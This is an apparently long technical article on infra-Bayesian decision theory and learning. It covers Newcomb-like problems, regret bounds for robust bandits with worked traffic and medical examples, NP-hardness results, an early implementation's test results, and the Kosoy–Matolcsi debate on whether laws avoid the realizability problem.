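*XOR blackmail* reverses the usual roles of the two classical theories. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent sends a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent won't. Paying is evidence that the house has no termites, but it doesn't affect whether the house has them. An agent that would pay loses $10,990 on average, while one that would refuse loses $10,000.

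| Problem | Best choice | Causal | Evidential | Repaired model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both | One box | One box |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Transparent, harder version, box full | One box | Both | Undefined | Either |
| The same with noise, many episodes | One box | Both | Both | One box |

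(Evidential decision theory has no answer in the fourth row because it would have to condition on an event of probability zero.)

On the AXRP podcast in 2021, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind, though the fourth row is an exception. She later told Filan (2022), in episode 14, that infra-Bayesianism behaves more or less like *functional decision theory* on Newcomb-like problems. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere, including inside a predictor's simulation. Functional decision theory gets every row right, but infra-Bayesianism is defined more exactly, in a form that a learning agent can run as code.

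The infra-Bayesian agent pays in counterfactual mugging partly because it chooses a whole policy in advance. A Bayesian that did the same, with a model of how Omega responds to policies, would also pay. The infra-Bayesian agent, however, doesn't need a hypothesis that links Omega's prediction to its actual policy. Nature can choose any prediction, and the link comes from judging each policy by its worst case.

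A reader objected that Nirvana is a trick, because the modeller adds impossible cases with a huge reward so that the agent will ignore them, and could have crossed them out instead. The objection is fair for Newcomb's problem. In counterfactual mugging, though, the agent's actions can contradict a false prediction only after heads, so the modeller can't cross out a whole case without comparing the prediction with the agent's entire policy. That comparison would also solve the harder transparent problem, but it makes the belief acausal, whereas a step-by-step model can check predictions only against what the agent actually does.

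The modeller must still include M_ν in the agent's prior, and M_ν already specifies that Omega predicts policies without mistakes and how it responds to them. If that model is right, the theorem establishes what the agent should do, but only for a patient agent that meets the problem many times.

The hypothesis must also leave the agent's choice open. Suppose pressing a button gives a reward of 0, leaving it alone gives 0.5, and contradicting the hypothesis counts as a reward of 1. If the hypothesis is a single distribution in which the agent leaves the button alone with probability 0.999, then pressing it is worth 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999, because pressing would almost certainly contradict the hypothesis. Leaving it alone is worth 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.5005, so the agent presses the button. If the hypothesis instead contains one distribution in which the agent certainly presses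 and another in which it certainly doesn't, the worst case is 0 for pressing and 0.5 for leaving the button alone, so the agent leaves it alone.

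## Regret bounds and a first implementation

If a class of laws is learnable, a patient enough agent eventually has almost no regret on any of them, but the definition doesn't limit how long that takes. Later work gives rates, mostly for robust bandits. Bandit theory uses rewards instead of losses and a fixed number of rounds T instead of a discount factor.

### The protocol

A robust bandit has a set of arms, a set of outcomes and a known function r(x, y) that gives the reward for outcome y of arm x. A hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) over outcomes to each arm x. One hypothesis in a known class is true, and the learner doesn't know which. Each round goes as follows:

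1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. Nature picks a distribution from h(x), where h is the true hypothesis.
3. The learner observes an outcome y from that distribution and receives r(x, y).

Nature's response can depend on the whole history and can differ when the learner pulls the same arm again.

Under h, arm x guarantees an expected reward of v_h(x) = min over P in h(x) of E_P[r(x, y)]. The best arm guarantees V_h = max over x of v_h(x). The learner's regret is

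R_T = T · V_h − E[total reward over T rounds],

where h is the true hypothesis and nature makes the expected total reward as low as it can.

Each hypothesis is a simple crisp causal law. It corresponds to a supra-MDP (a decision process with set-valued transitions) in which nature's options depend only on the current arm, not on the state. Nature's possible strategies are the copolicies that generate the law.

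R_T is the regret against this law. Pulling the best arm every round guarantees an expected total reward of T · V_h. No policy can guarantee more, since nature can always choose the worst distribution in the pulled arm's set, which keeps the expected reward per round at V_h or below.

When there are only a few arms, an older algorithm already works. In an *adversarial bandit*, rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round, and regret is measured against the single arm that would have earned the most in hindsight. Exp3, a standard randomised algorithm, keeps this regret to about √(KT) for K arms and T rounds. Under a robust hypothesis, some arm would have earned at least V_h per round in expectation. The best arm in hindsight earns at least as much, so Exp3's bound also limits R_T. With ten arms and a million rounds, the bound is about 3,200, or 0.003 per round. With a million arms, it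 is a million, or one per round, which guarantees nothing. The newer results are therefore mainly useful when there are very many or infinitely many arms.

### Traffic lights with unpredictable drivers

Kosoy gives an example with infinitely many arms. A city has a road from a residential neighbourhood to the beach and another from the neighbourhood to the cinema. A third road crosses both, with traffic lights at the two intersections. Each day the learner sets how long each light stays green and red, and then observes how many trips people made on each road.

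Suppose that at one intersection the neighbourhood's drivers have a green light for g seconds and a red one for s seconds. A driver meets the red light with probability s/(g + s) and then waits s/2 on average, so the average wait is s²/(2(g + s)). For the drivers on the crossing road it is g²/(2(g + s)). The reward is minus the total wait.

Residents need a certain amount of leisure, so the expected number of their trips is a constant t. The model doesn't predict how they divide these trips between beach and cinema, which depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. The expected traffic on the crossing road is another constant, u. A hypothesis consists of the numbers t and u. Its credal set contains every distribution over the day's traffic with these expected totals, whatever the split.

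The total wait depends linearly on the split, so the worst case is always that everyone drives to the same place. To put numbers on this, let each light last between 20 and 60 seconds, and let t = 0.8 and u = 0.05, as fractions of the heaviest possible traffic. Some settings then have these total waits:

| Green/red at the beach crossing | Green/red at the cinema crossing | Wait if all go to the beach | Wait if all go to the cinema |
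| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20/20 | 20/20 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 40/20 | 40/20 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 60/20 | 20/60 | 3.25 | 19.25 |

The second setting has the least bad worst case. The third is the best choice if everyone goes to the beach, but a very bad one if everyone changes their mind.

The learner doesn't know t or u at first. It can estimate both from daily averages, and it never has to predict the split. An ordinary bandit model would need a fixed distribution of traffic for each setting, but the split changes. The usual adversarial models for infinitely many arms don't fit either, because they require the reward to vary smoothly with the setting, and drivers may all switch destination when a red light gets slightly too long.

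### An optimistic algorithm

Kosoy proved the first regret bound for a large family of such problems, under assumptions that the traffic example satisfies:

- A hypothesis restricts only the *expected* outcome for each arm, not the rest of the distribution.
- The restrictions are linear equations, such as "the expected trips to the beach and the cinema add up to t".
- A finite number of parameters identifies the hypothesis, and the equations depend linearly on them.
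- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too steeply.

The equations can also fix some conditional probabilities and leave others open. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medication every month. Two of the patient's symptoms follow known formulas with unknown constants specific to that patient. A third is poorly understood and may depend on the patient's whole history, so the hypotheses make no prediction about it.

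Kosoy's algorithm keeps a list of the hypotheses that the data haven't ruled out, and repeats these steps:

1. Take the hypothesis on the list with the highest guaranteed value V_h.
2. Pull its best arm until the average outcome is precise enough to shorten the list considerably.
3. Remove the hypotheses that clearly conflict with this average.

This is *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, a standard principle for ordinary bandits. It still works when nature is adversarial. The true hypothesis is very likely still on the list, so the chosen hypothesis has at least as high a value. If the average outcome agrees with the chosen hypothesis, the average reward is at least that value, and the learner has no regret apart from noise. Nature can therefore cause regret only through outcomes that are evidence against the chosen hypothesis. Those outcomes shrink the list, which can't shrink considerably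 many times.

The resulting regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The average regret per round falls as 1/√T, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound, because the algorithm only pulls arms that are best under some hypothesis. The bound grows with the square of the number of parameters, and it also depends on the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the outcome set. When the solutions are almost tangent to the boundary, a tiny error in the equations can greatly change the allowed outcomes. Kosoy proved that some dependence on this angle is unavoidable.

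No algorithm can improve on √T regret in general, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and have a lower bound of this order. But regret can grow as slowly as log T if the hypotheses are clearly separated. If a hypothesis h′ looks at least as good as the true hypothesis h, but its best arm is not optimal under h, Kosoy requires the expected outcomes that h and h′ allow for that arm to be at least g > 0 apart. Every mistake then produces evidence at a steady rate, and the regret is of order (log T)/g. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of T is about 14, although the two bounds have different constant factors.

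This condition holds if the optimal arm's worst case exceeds the *best* case of every other arm by g. Suppose the optimal arm guarantees 0.6. Another arm that yields between 0.2 and 0.5 leaves a gap of 0.1, but one that yields between 0.2 and 0.7 doesn't meet the condition, because nature can make it look like the better arm. In ordinary bandits, where each arm has one expected reward, a difference between these rewards is enough.

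The restriction to equations matters because regret can grow almost linearly when hypotheses are inequalities. In one of Kosoy's constructions, each hypothesis is in the limit an inequality that confines the expected outcome to an unknown half of a ball. In D dimensions, regret then grows at least as fast as T to the power (D − 3)/(D − 1), which is T^0.8 for D = 11 and T^0.98 for D = 101. Inequalities are natural hypotheses, such as "the probability of extinction is between 0.08 and 0.2". They don't cause this problem when there are few arms, because Exp3 can handle such cases.

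### Which classes allow a power law?

Appel and Kosoy dropped the linear structure and asked which hypothesis classes permit regret of order Tᵖ for some p below 1. This is stricter than learnability as defined earlier, which allows regret to vanish at any speed.

Their answer needs a way to say that one hypothesis looks like another. For credal sets Ψ and Φ and a distance D between distributions, they define the one-sided distance

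D(Ψ → Φ) = max over P in Ψ of min over Q in Φ of D(P, Q).

The distance from Ψ to Φ is zero exactly when Φ contains Ψ. For example, let the probability of red be in [0.3, 0.4] under Ψ and in [0.2, 0.6] under Φ, and let D be the absolute difference between two probabilities. The distance from Ψ to Φ is 0, and the distance from Φ to Ψ is 0.2. The distance is asymmetric because of what data can rule out. If the actual probabilities always stay within Ψ, they also stay within Φ, so no amount of data can be evidence against Φ. But if they range over all of Φ, the data can rule out Ψ.

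In ordinary bandits and reinforcement learning, the *decision-estimation coefficient* measures how hard a class of hypotheses is to learn. Some hypotheses look almost the same as the learner's current estimate under the arms it plans to pull, so the learner can't tell from those pulls whether one of them is true. The coefficient is the largest regret the learner risks under such a hypothesis if it plans its pulls as well as possible. When the coefficient is small, every round brings either low regret or useful information.

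Appel and Kosoy's version for credal sets is

dec_ε(M̄) = min over p, max over μ of E[V_M − f(a)], subject to E[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε².

Here M̄ is the estimate, p is the learner's distribution over arms a, and f(a) is the worst-case reward of arm a under M̄. The maximum is over weightings μ of the hypotheses M with a total weight of at most 1. D is the *Hellinger distance*, whose square for finitely many outcomes is half the sum of (√P(o) − √Q(o))². The weights make the cutoff gradual. A hypothesis at a squared distance of 2ε² cannot receive full weight, but it can receive a weight of 1/2, so half its regret still counts. The coefficient of the whole class is the highest value over all estimates M̄.

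The algorithm that goes with the coefficient makes a new estimate each round and draws an arm from the best p. Its regret over T rounds is at most about

2T · dec_ε + α, with ε² = β/T,

where β bounds the estimator's total squared error and α bounds how much it overestimates rewards in total. An ordinary estimator with small errors can't overestimate rewards by much, but with credal sets this can happen. Suppose that the true hypothesis only says that an arm pays at least 0.7, that the arm in fact always pays 0.8, and that the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction agrees perfectly with the hypothesis, yet it is 0.1 too high in every round.

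To control both quantities, Appel and Kosoy built an estimator that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's forecast when the two disagree. Another bettor, the pessimist, profits when the forecast overestimates the reward. The forecasts keep the total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep winning forever. The bettor for a true hypothesis would keep winning if the forecasts stayed far from that hypothesis, and the pessimist would keep winning if they stayed too high. For a class of 1,000 hypotheses and a failure probability of 0.001, the total squared error stays below ln(2,000,000) ≈ 14.5, however many rounds there are. This is close to what Bayesian updating achieves with ordinary hypotheses.

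The coefficient separates the classes that allow a power law from those that don't. If it shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and a suitable estimator exists, then regret of order Tᵖ with p < 1 is possible. If it shrinks more slowly than every positive power, no algorithm achieves that. The exponents themselves are less certain. Leaving estimation errors and logarithms aside, the theorems give:

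| Coefficient shrinks like | Regret of the algorithm is at most | Regret of any algorithm is at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ε | T^(1/2) | No bound from this theorem |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

For Kosoy's linear problems, the coefficient shrinks about as fast as ε. This again gives regret of order √T, and the factor for the number of parameters is no longer squared.

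#### Learning a supra-MDP in episodes

The framework also covers problems with states, if the process restarts every H steps. An "arm" is then a complete policy for one episode, and the outcome is everything that happens in the episode. For S states, A actions and T episodes, Appel and Kosoy obtained a regret bound of order H√(S³AT). An earlier bound, from work on learning in games, was H²(SAT²)^(1/3).

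The earlier bound has an extra factor of H because it doesn't assume, as the new one does, that nature can always keep the expected reward for the rest of an episode at or below 1. It is fairer to remove this factor before comparing the rates. With 10 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, and without constants and logarithms, the bounds per episode are:

| Episodes | New bound | Earlier bound | Earlier bound without the extra H |
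| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁶ | 0.63 | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| 10⁸ | 0.063 | 0.74 | 0.074 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.0063 | 0.16 | 0.016 |

After the adjustment, the new bound is better only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes here, so it won't help a learner with a moderate amount of data and more than a few states.

A supra-MDP can have credal sets of any convex shape, so no finite list of parameters describes the whole class. Appel and Kosoy replace every such process with a vaguer one. For each step and state, the vaguer process has one recommended action and a single inequality about what follows it, with no constraint on what follows the other actions. If the original process is true, so is its replacement, and low regret on the replacement implies low regret on the original. The learner can therefore ignore most of the detail in the original hypothesis.

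### Why not compete with the best action in hindsight?

Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the best worst-case value. Adversarial bandit theory uses a more demanding standard, the best fixed choice in hindsight, which would extend naturally to episodes. Appel and Kosoy reject it because, for some supra-MDPs, regret by that standard has a lower bound exponential in the length of the episode.

The earlier example of a terminal that rewards only a secret string of bits shows how a learner can have no regret against the best worst-case value and still do much worse than the best policy in hindsight. Suppose the agent types one bit per step, and the hypothesis allows nature to choose any reward between 0 and 1 at the end of each episode. The best policy in hindsight types the right string every time, but with 40 steps per episode, the learner needs over 500 billion episodes on average to find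 that string. The best worst-case value under this hypothesis is 0, because nature could choose a reward of 0 whatever the agent types, so the learner has no regret relative to that value.

Under the weaker standard, the learner's average reward still approaches or exceeds the strongest guarantee among the hypotheses that hold, so the learner can do better than the worst case when nature is harmless. In the traffic example, suppose the class also contains hypotheses that fix the split, and everyone in fact always goes to the beach. The average wait then falls to about 3.25 or less. If the class contains only hypotheses that leave the split open, the guarantee is 4.0, and the learner may never exploit the residents' regular habits.

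### Which problems can a computer solve?

These bounds depend on the number of rounds and don't limit the computing time between them. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak described a learner with regret of order √T whose running time is polynomial in T and in the length of the problem's description. It works for a special case of Kosoy's linear problems. The set of arms x and the set of outcomes y are both balls, the reward is linear, and the expected outcome satisfies equations Cy + Bx + d = 0 with unknown coefficients. The solution set must also not be tangent or nearly tangent to the outcome ball.

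Under these equations, all vectors (1, x, m), where m is an expected outcome that nature can choose for arm x, lie in one flat subspace. The learner doesn't know this subspace, but it keeps an ellipsoid that stretches in the directions that nature has used so far. Let p(x, y) measure how far the vector (1, x, y) sticks out of the ellipsoid. The learner gives each arm the score

U(x) = min over y of [ r(x, y) + λ · p(x, y) ]

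and pulls the arm with the highest score. A bad outcome lowers an arm's score only if it resembles something that nature has already done. The scores are therefore optimistic, and the learner needn't find out about options that nature never uses.

The learner keeps pulling the same arm and tracks the average outcome ȳ. After n pulls it calculates n · p(x, ȳ). When this number reaches 1, the outcomes have provided new information, so the learner enlarges the ellipsoid and computes new scores. A stretch of n pulls adds at most about λ + n/λ to the regret. Each enlargement at least doubles the determinant of the matrix that defines the ellipsoid, which can happen only about log T times. The total regret is thus about λ log T + T/λ, and setting λ = √T gives √T up to a logarithmic factor.

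A simpler version of the learner always waits for a fixed number of pulls before it enlarges the ellipsoid, and its regret is of order T^(2/3) rather than √T. Over a million rounds, this means a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the improvement to √T.

Finding the arm with the highest score is the hard part of the computation. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite it as a quadratic optimisation problem with six constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. Daniel Bienstock proved that a computer can solve such problems to high accuracy in polynomial time.

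#### Small changes that make the problem hard

The result doesn't extend far, because several nearby problems are *NP-hard*. This means that an efficient algorithm for any of them would give efficient algorithms for many other problems that seem to have none.

| Change to the linear problem | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| The arms form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart) | Still easy, because Exp3 can treat the corners as a short list of arms |
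| The outcomes form a simplex | NP-hard |
| The arms form a general polytope, such as a cube | NP-hard |
| The coefficients of the outcome depend on the arm | NP-hard |

In the last three cases, *planning* is hard, so a computer can't efficiently find the best arm even if it knows the true hypothesis. Learning must then be hard too, because we could use an efficient learner to plan efficiently, by simulating it against a nature that follows the known hypothesis and plays its worst distributions, and seeing which arms the learner ends up pulling.

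Finding the best arm can be NP-hard when the arms form a cube. Given a network of points and links, each arm assigns a number xᵢ between −1 and 1 to each point i. Kosoy and Pathak choose the hypothesis so that the worst-case reward rises with the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all links. This sum is largest at a corner of the cube, where every number is −1 or 1. A corner splits the points into two groups, and each link between the groups adds 4 to the sum. The best arm therefore gives the split with the most links between the groups, and finding this split is NP-hard.

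The result for simplex outcomes is the most discouraging for the general theory. A simplex is the set of all probability distributions over finitely many outcomes, so linear equations on it are among the simplest hypotheses. Exp3 still works if there are only a few arms, but not if the arms fill a ball.

Learning can also be hard when planning is easy. Kosoy and Pathak construct a problem in which each arm is a set of k points out of n, and each hypothesis also corresponds to such a set. The hypothesis fixes the expected value of every pair of its points at 1 and lets nature choose a value between 0 and 1 for every other pair. The reward is the average value of the pairs inside the arm. Planning is easy for a learner that knows the hypothesis, because the best arm consists of the same k points.

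Suppose nature shows the same network in every round, with a value of 1 for each linked pair and 0 for each unlinked pair. If some k points are all linked to each other, these values are consistent with the hypothesis for those points, under which the best arm guarantees 1. A learner with low regret must then find k points that are all linked, which is another classic NP-hard problem. The learner has seen the whole network after the first round, so it is limited by computing power rather than data.

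### The first software agent

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published what they describe as the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The agent stores its belief as a finite list of a-measures, the scaled distributions with offsets that the update rule requires. It updates every a-measure after each observation and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value from a list of candidates. The update never creates new corners in the set of a-measures, so the list doesn't grow. The agent handles only problems without states and uses none of the learning algorithms above.

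The first test of the program used a single a-measure. This leaves no Knightian uncertainty, so the infra-Bayesian agent should act like a Bayesian one. Aryal and colleagues ran both agents on four two-armed bandits with the same random numbers, and the results were identical.

#### Two arms with known intervals

In the second test, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step in a way the agent doesn't know. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per step, compared with 0.3 for arm 1.

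Each Bayesian rival had a prior that put all its weight on a single corner of the permitted region. A rival that is certain of 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 pulls arm 1. Its regret, measured here against the better arm in the true environment, can reach 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 per pull. The infra-Bayesian agent pulls arm 2, so its regret is at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. But Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted region would also have chosen arm 2. The test therefore shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the intervals don't supply, not that a sensible Bayesian would do worse.

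#### Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor

The agent also played Newcomb's problem with the payoffs used earlier and a predictor of accuracy q. Taking one box is worth 10q on average, and taking both is worth 11(1 − q) + q = 11 − 10q. One box is better when q is above 0.55, and the agent switched from two boxes to one at this point.

The program was given the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depends on the agent's policy, so it had nothing to learn and no Knightian uncertainty. Any agent that compares whole policies using this information would make the same choice. The test didn't use the repaired model, in which nature chooses the prediction and false predictions lead to contradictions.

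#### The trap bandit

The last test comes closest to a problem that could favour worst-case reasoning. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000.

The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm gives a reward more often, but has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe. The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to the world being risky. The greedy Bayesian agent always pulls the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is measured against the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

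| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

These figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull of the trapped arm. That arm is then worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, against 0.3 for the other, so each pull adds 9.6 to the regret. In the mostly risky setting, the infra-Bayesian agent and the well-informed Bayesian typically pulled the trapped arm once. The Bayesian with the wrong prior pulled it more than 60 times, because it expected the arm to be safe until a catastrophe proved that the world was risky. *Thompson sampling*, which picks arms according to a hypothesis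 drawn at random from the posterior, barely helped. Its median regret with the same wrong prior was 595.2.

The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage in this test depends on how wrong the rival's prior is. A Bayesian that gives a risky world probability w and knows which arm gives a reward more often values that arm at 0.7 − 10w and the other at 0.3. It therefore avoids the more often rewarded arm whenever w is above 0.04. A Bayesian that had no idea whether the world was safe and chose w = 0.5 would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent.

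In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent was the one that did badly. Each time it pulls the wrong arm in a safe world, it adds 0.4 to its regret, so a median regret of 39.6 means that it pulled the wrong arm 99 times out of 100. Once it could tell which arm gave a reward more often, it avoided that arm, because the arm's worst case was still a risky world. Its belief gave safe and risky worlds no weights, so the low share of risky worlds made no difference. It also didn't try the arm to find out more. Its regret therefore grows linearly with the number of pulls, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. The regret bounds compare the agent with the best worst-case value, and by that standard avoiding the arm is the right choice and adds no regret.

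The designer could instead treat "safe" and "risky" as two separate laws with prior weights. With a weight of 0.01 for the risky law, the agent would pull the arm with the higher reward in safe worlds. But neither law would contain Knightian uncertainty, so the agent would be an ordinary Bayesian and just as vulnerable to a wrong prior.

The trap bandit, which Aryal and colleagues present as a test of misspecification, doesn't contain the kind of world that motivated infra-Bayesianism, one that none of the agent's complete descriptions fits. The Bayesian with the wrong prior still gave risky worlds a probability of 0.01, so the truth was among its hypotheses, and a single catastrophe was enough to correct it.

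## Does replacing environments with laws remove the realizability problem?

The aim stated in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* was "to solve the problem of prior misspecification", which arises when the true environment is not among a Bayesian agent's hypotheses. The case that laws solve it rests on four premises:

1. Any class of environments that a designer can write down and an agent can learn leaves out the true environment.
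2. A class of laws that meets the same two conditions can contain a law that the true environment satisfies.
3. The agent can learn that law.
4. The law's worst-case value, meaning the best result that any policy guarantees under it, is worth having.

Some law is always true, which is a trivial theorem because every environment satisfies the law that permits everything. Whether an agent can learn the law depends on the class of laws it considers. Infra-Bayes-optimal policies learn every learnable class, but a class with traps may not be learnable. The other two premises are judgements, one about which environments people can list and the other about how useful the true laws on a list are.

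If all four premises hold, an agent that uses laws as hypotheses has a useful guarantee in cases where an agent that uses single environments has none. The guarantee still depends on a form of realizability, because the true environment must satisfy at least one law on the agent's list. This is a weaker assumption than requiring the true environment itself to be on the list, but how much weaker depends on how informative the law has to be.

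Learnability also places no limit on computing time. Kosoy and Pathak call a learner efficient only if it runs in polynomial time and its regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(1−α) for some fixed α > 0. Requiring only that average regret vanish would not be enough, because a slow learner could postpone its long computation until the running time counted as polynomial in the length of its history. Their efficient learner works only for a narrow class of linear problems.

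### Finding the truth without being able to compute it

The usual argument for the first premise is that an agent can't learn a world that takes more computation than the agent can perform. A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gave a counterexample. A hidden function takes a network of points and links and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other, or the size of the largest group with no links between its points. Both functions are NP-hard to compute, but a learner that can choose the network needs only one query to tell which one it faces. If it asks about a network of n points in which every pair is linked, the answer is n for the first function and 1 for the second.

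The commenter concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the class as a whole, not on how hard its members are to compute. Kosoy accepted the example but called such classes contrived. She finds it extremely implausible that a class could be practical to specify, feasible to learn and also contain an exact description of the universe. Designers need a learning algorithm because they don't know many of the things the agent should know, and writing in even the things they do know takes too much work. They therefore have to start from a very broad class.

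Any two of Kosoy's three conditions are easy to meet. The class of all computable environments is easy to specify and contains the truth if physics is computable, but no agent can feasibly learn it. The class of environments with two levers is easy to specify and learn, but it doesn't contain the real world. A class whose only member is the true environment needs no learning, but specifying it would require already knowing everything about the universe.

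In the counterexample, the learner knows which function is right after its query, but it still can't compute that function for a large network that somebody else has chosen. If its loss depends on predicting those values, it does little better than before the query. So an agent can sometimes learn without simulation, but it often needs simulation to act well. Kosoy's claim is plausible, but nobody has proved it.

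### How much a more detailed law adds

David Matolcsi, who studied the theory under Kosoy, doubts that useful laws can be much simpler than environments. His main example, in *A very non technical introduction to infra Bayesianism*, is an agent that predicts a sequence of bits. The bit at position n is 1 if n is *square-free* (no square number above 1 divides it) and 0 otherwise. The sequence begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1.

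Suppose first that the agent's hypotheses are environments, and that each is a finite-state machine, possibly a random one. The chance that any given machine keeps producing the square-free sequence approaches zero as the sequence gets longer. A policy can therefore have low regret on the whole class and still contain an exception that makes it guess the opposite of the square-free sequence's next bit whenever all the bits so far match that sequence. The actual bits are the square-free sequence, so this policy is wrong every time. Matolcsi doesn't expect training to produce this particular exception, but he argues that low regret on the class doesn't rule it out.

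When the hypotheses are laws, each is a finite-state machine in which some states fix the next bit and others leave it to nature. "Every fourth bit is 0" is such a law, and it holds for the square-free sequence because multiples of 4 are never square-free. An agent that guesses 0 at those positions is right at least a quarter of the time, whatever the other bits are. A policy with low regret against this law must do about as well in every environment the law permits, including the square-free sequence. The policy with the exception is always wrong on that sequence, so it has high regret against the law.

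More detailed laws of this kind give better guarantees:

| Positions where the bit must be 0 | States in the machine | Guaranteed share of correct guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0% |
| Multiples of 4 | 4 | 25% |
| Multiples of 4 or 9 | 36 | 33.3% |
| Multiples of 4, 9 or 25 | 900 | 36% |
| Multiples of 4, 9, 25 or 49 | 44,100 | 37.3% |

The law in the first row is always true and guarantees nothing. Adding three states brings most of the benefit, and the next 44,096 add only about 12 percentage points. The limit of the guarantee is 1 − 6/π², or 39.2%, which is the share of positions that are not square-free. So a law can be far simpler than the truth and still be useful, but the guarantee here stays far below the 100% that an agent could achieve by testing whether each number is square-free.

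The guarantee covers only the total number of correct guesses. An agent that always guesses 1 is right 60.8% of the time, which satisfies every row of the table, even though it gets every fourth bit wrong. Matolcsi was only moderately satisfied with this, because learning a pattern the agent has seen millions of times would seem more natural. Kosoy replied that a wrong guess at a fourth bit might make other bits easier to predict, and that the agent's overall success is what matters.

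These figures assume that nature can foresee all of the agent's guesses. If the agent had a fair coin whose tosses nature couldn't foresee, it could guess 0 at every fourth position and toss the coin elsewhere, which would make it right at least 62.5% of the time on average. Always guessing 1 falls short of that, so low regret would rule out that policy.

### When the law leaves a large part of the loss open

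Suppose a commuter loses 0.5 each day she arrives late and another 0.5 each day her office has a power cut. Under the one law she considers, the train makes her late with probability at most 0.1 each day. The law puts no limits on road traffic or the power supply. Her worst-case expected loss per day is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.55 if she takes the train and 1 if she drives, so the law is informative enough for her to choose the train.

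But in a world where the power never fails, she could be late every day and lose only 0.5, which is better than the guarantee. Suppose her policy is to drive until the first power cut, then take the train forever. In the worst case, a traffic jam and a power cut both happen on the first day, and her loss that day exceeds the guarantee by 0.45. The policy's regret against the law is therefore at most 0.45(1 − γ), which goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. If the power is reliable and the road is always jammed, this policy makes her late every day, even though she knows that the train would be late at most one day in ten.

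Matolcsi tells a similar story about an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. These events are better than any of its laws had led it to expect, and together they outweigh the pain of a burn. The regret bound then no longer gives the agent a reason to keep its hand off the stove.

Kosoy replied that a natural learning algorithm wouldn't behave like this. An optimistic algorithm, for example, would touch the stove only if some still-plausible hypothesis favoured doing so. She also tried to find a formal requirement, stronger than low regret, that would rule out the behaviour. One difficulty is that two laws can both be true even though no policy is optimal for both. She suggested that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove now and then, because it can never rule out that doing so has good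 effects elsewhere.

The obvious remedy is to add laws that limit the unexplained losses. If another law also limits the chance of a power cut to 0.1 each day, whatever happened before, taking the train has a worst-case loss of only 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. An agent that learns this law can't be late every day. The designer could include many such laws, each with a different limit.

Matolcsi objects that the true environment may not satisfy any useful limit. Suppose that days with and without power come in runs that double in length, like the coin flips that Laplace's rule predicted badly. A power cut is certain on some days, so no limit below 1 on the daily probability of a power cut is true. A law that allows at most 35 power cuts in any 100 days also fails, because some runs of power cuts last more than 35 days. A limit on the average over the agent's whole life would have to depend on the discount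 factor γ, which would undermine learnability. Matolcsi's example is the hypothesis that the stove burns the agent at most 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and then turns things to gold. The agent's effective lifetime is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so it would have to spend half its life touching stoves to test this.

He concludes that an infra-Bayesian agent probably needs unfeasibly detailed laws to work well. He grants that laws can be less detailed than environments and thinks the theory improves somewhat on classical guarantees. Kosoy is more hopeful that the agent's list will contain a law that describes the truth in less detail but is still informative.

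The two examples partly support each of them. Four states were enough for a useful prediction about an infinite sequence, but the commuter's guarantee was weak because her law omitted something that could add 0.5 a day to her loss. So the laws have to cover the main sources of loss but can ignore everything else. That seems feasible for an agent with a narrow task, but Matolcsi's doubt is much harder to dismiss for an agent whose loss depends on most of what happens in the world.

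#### Silence about places that nobody observes

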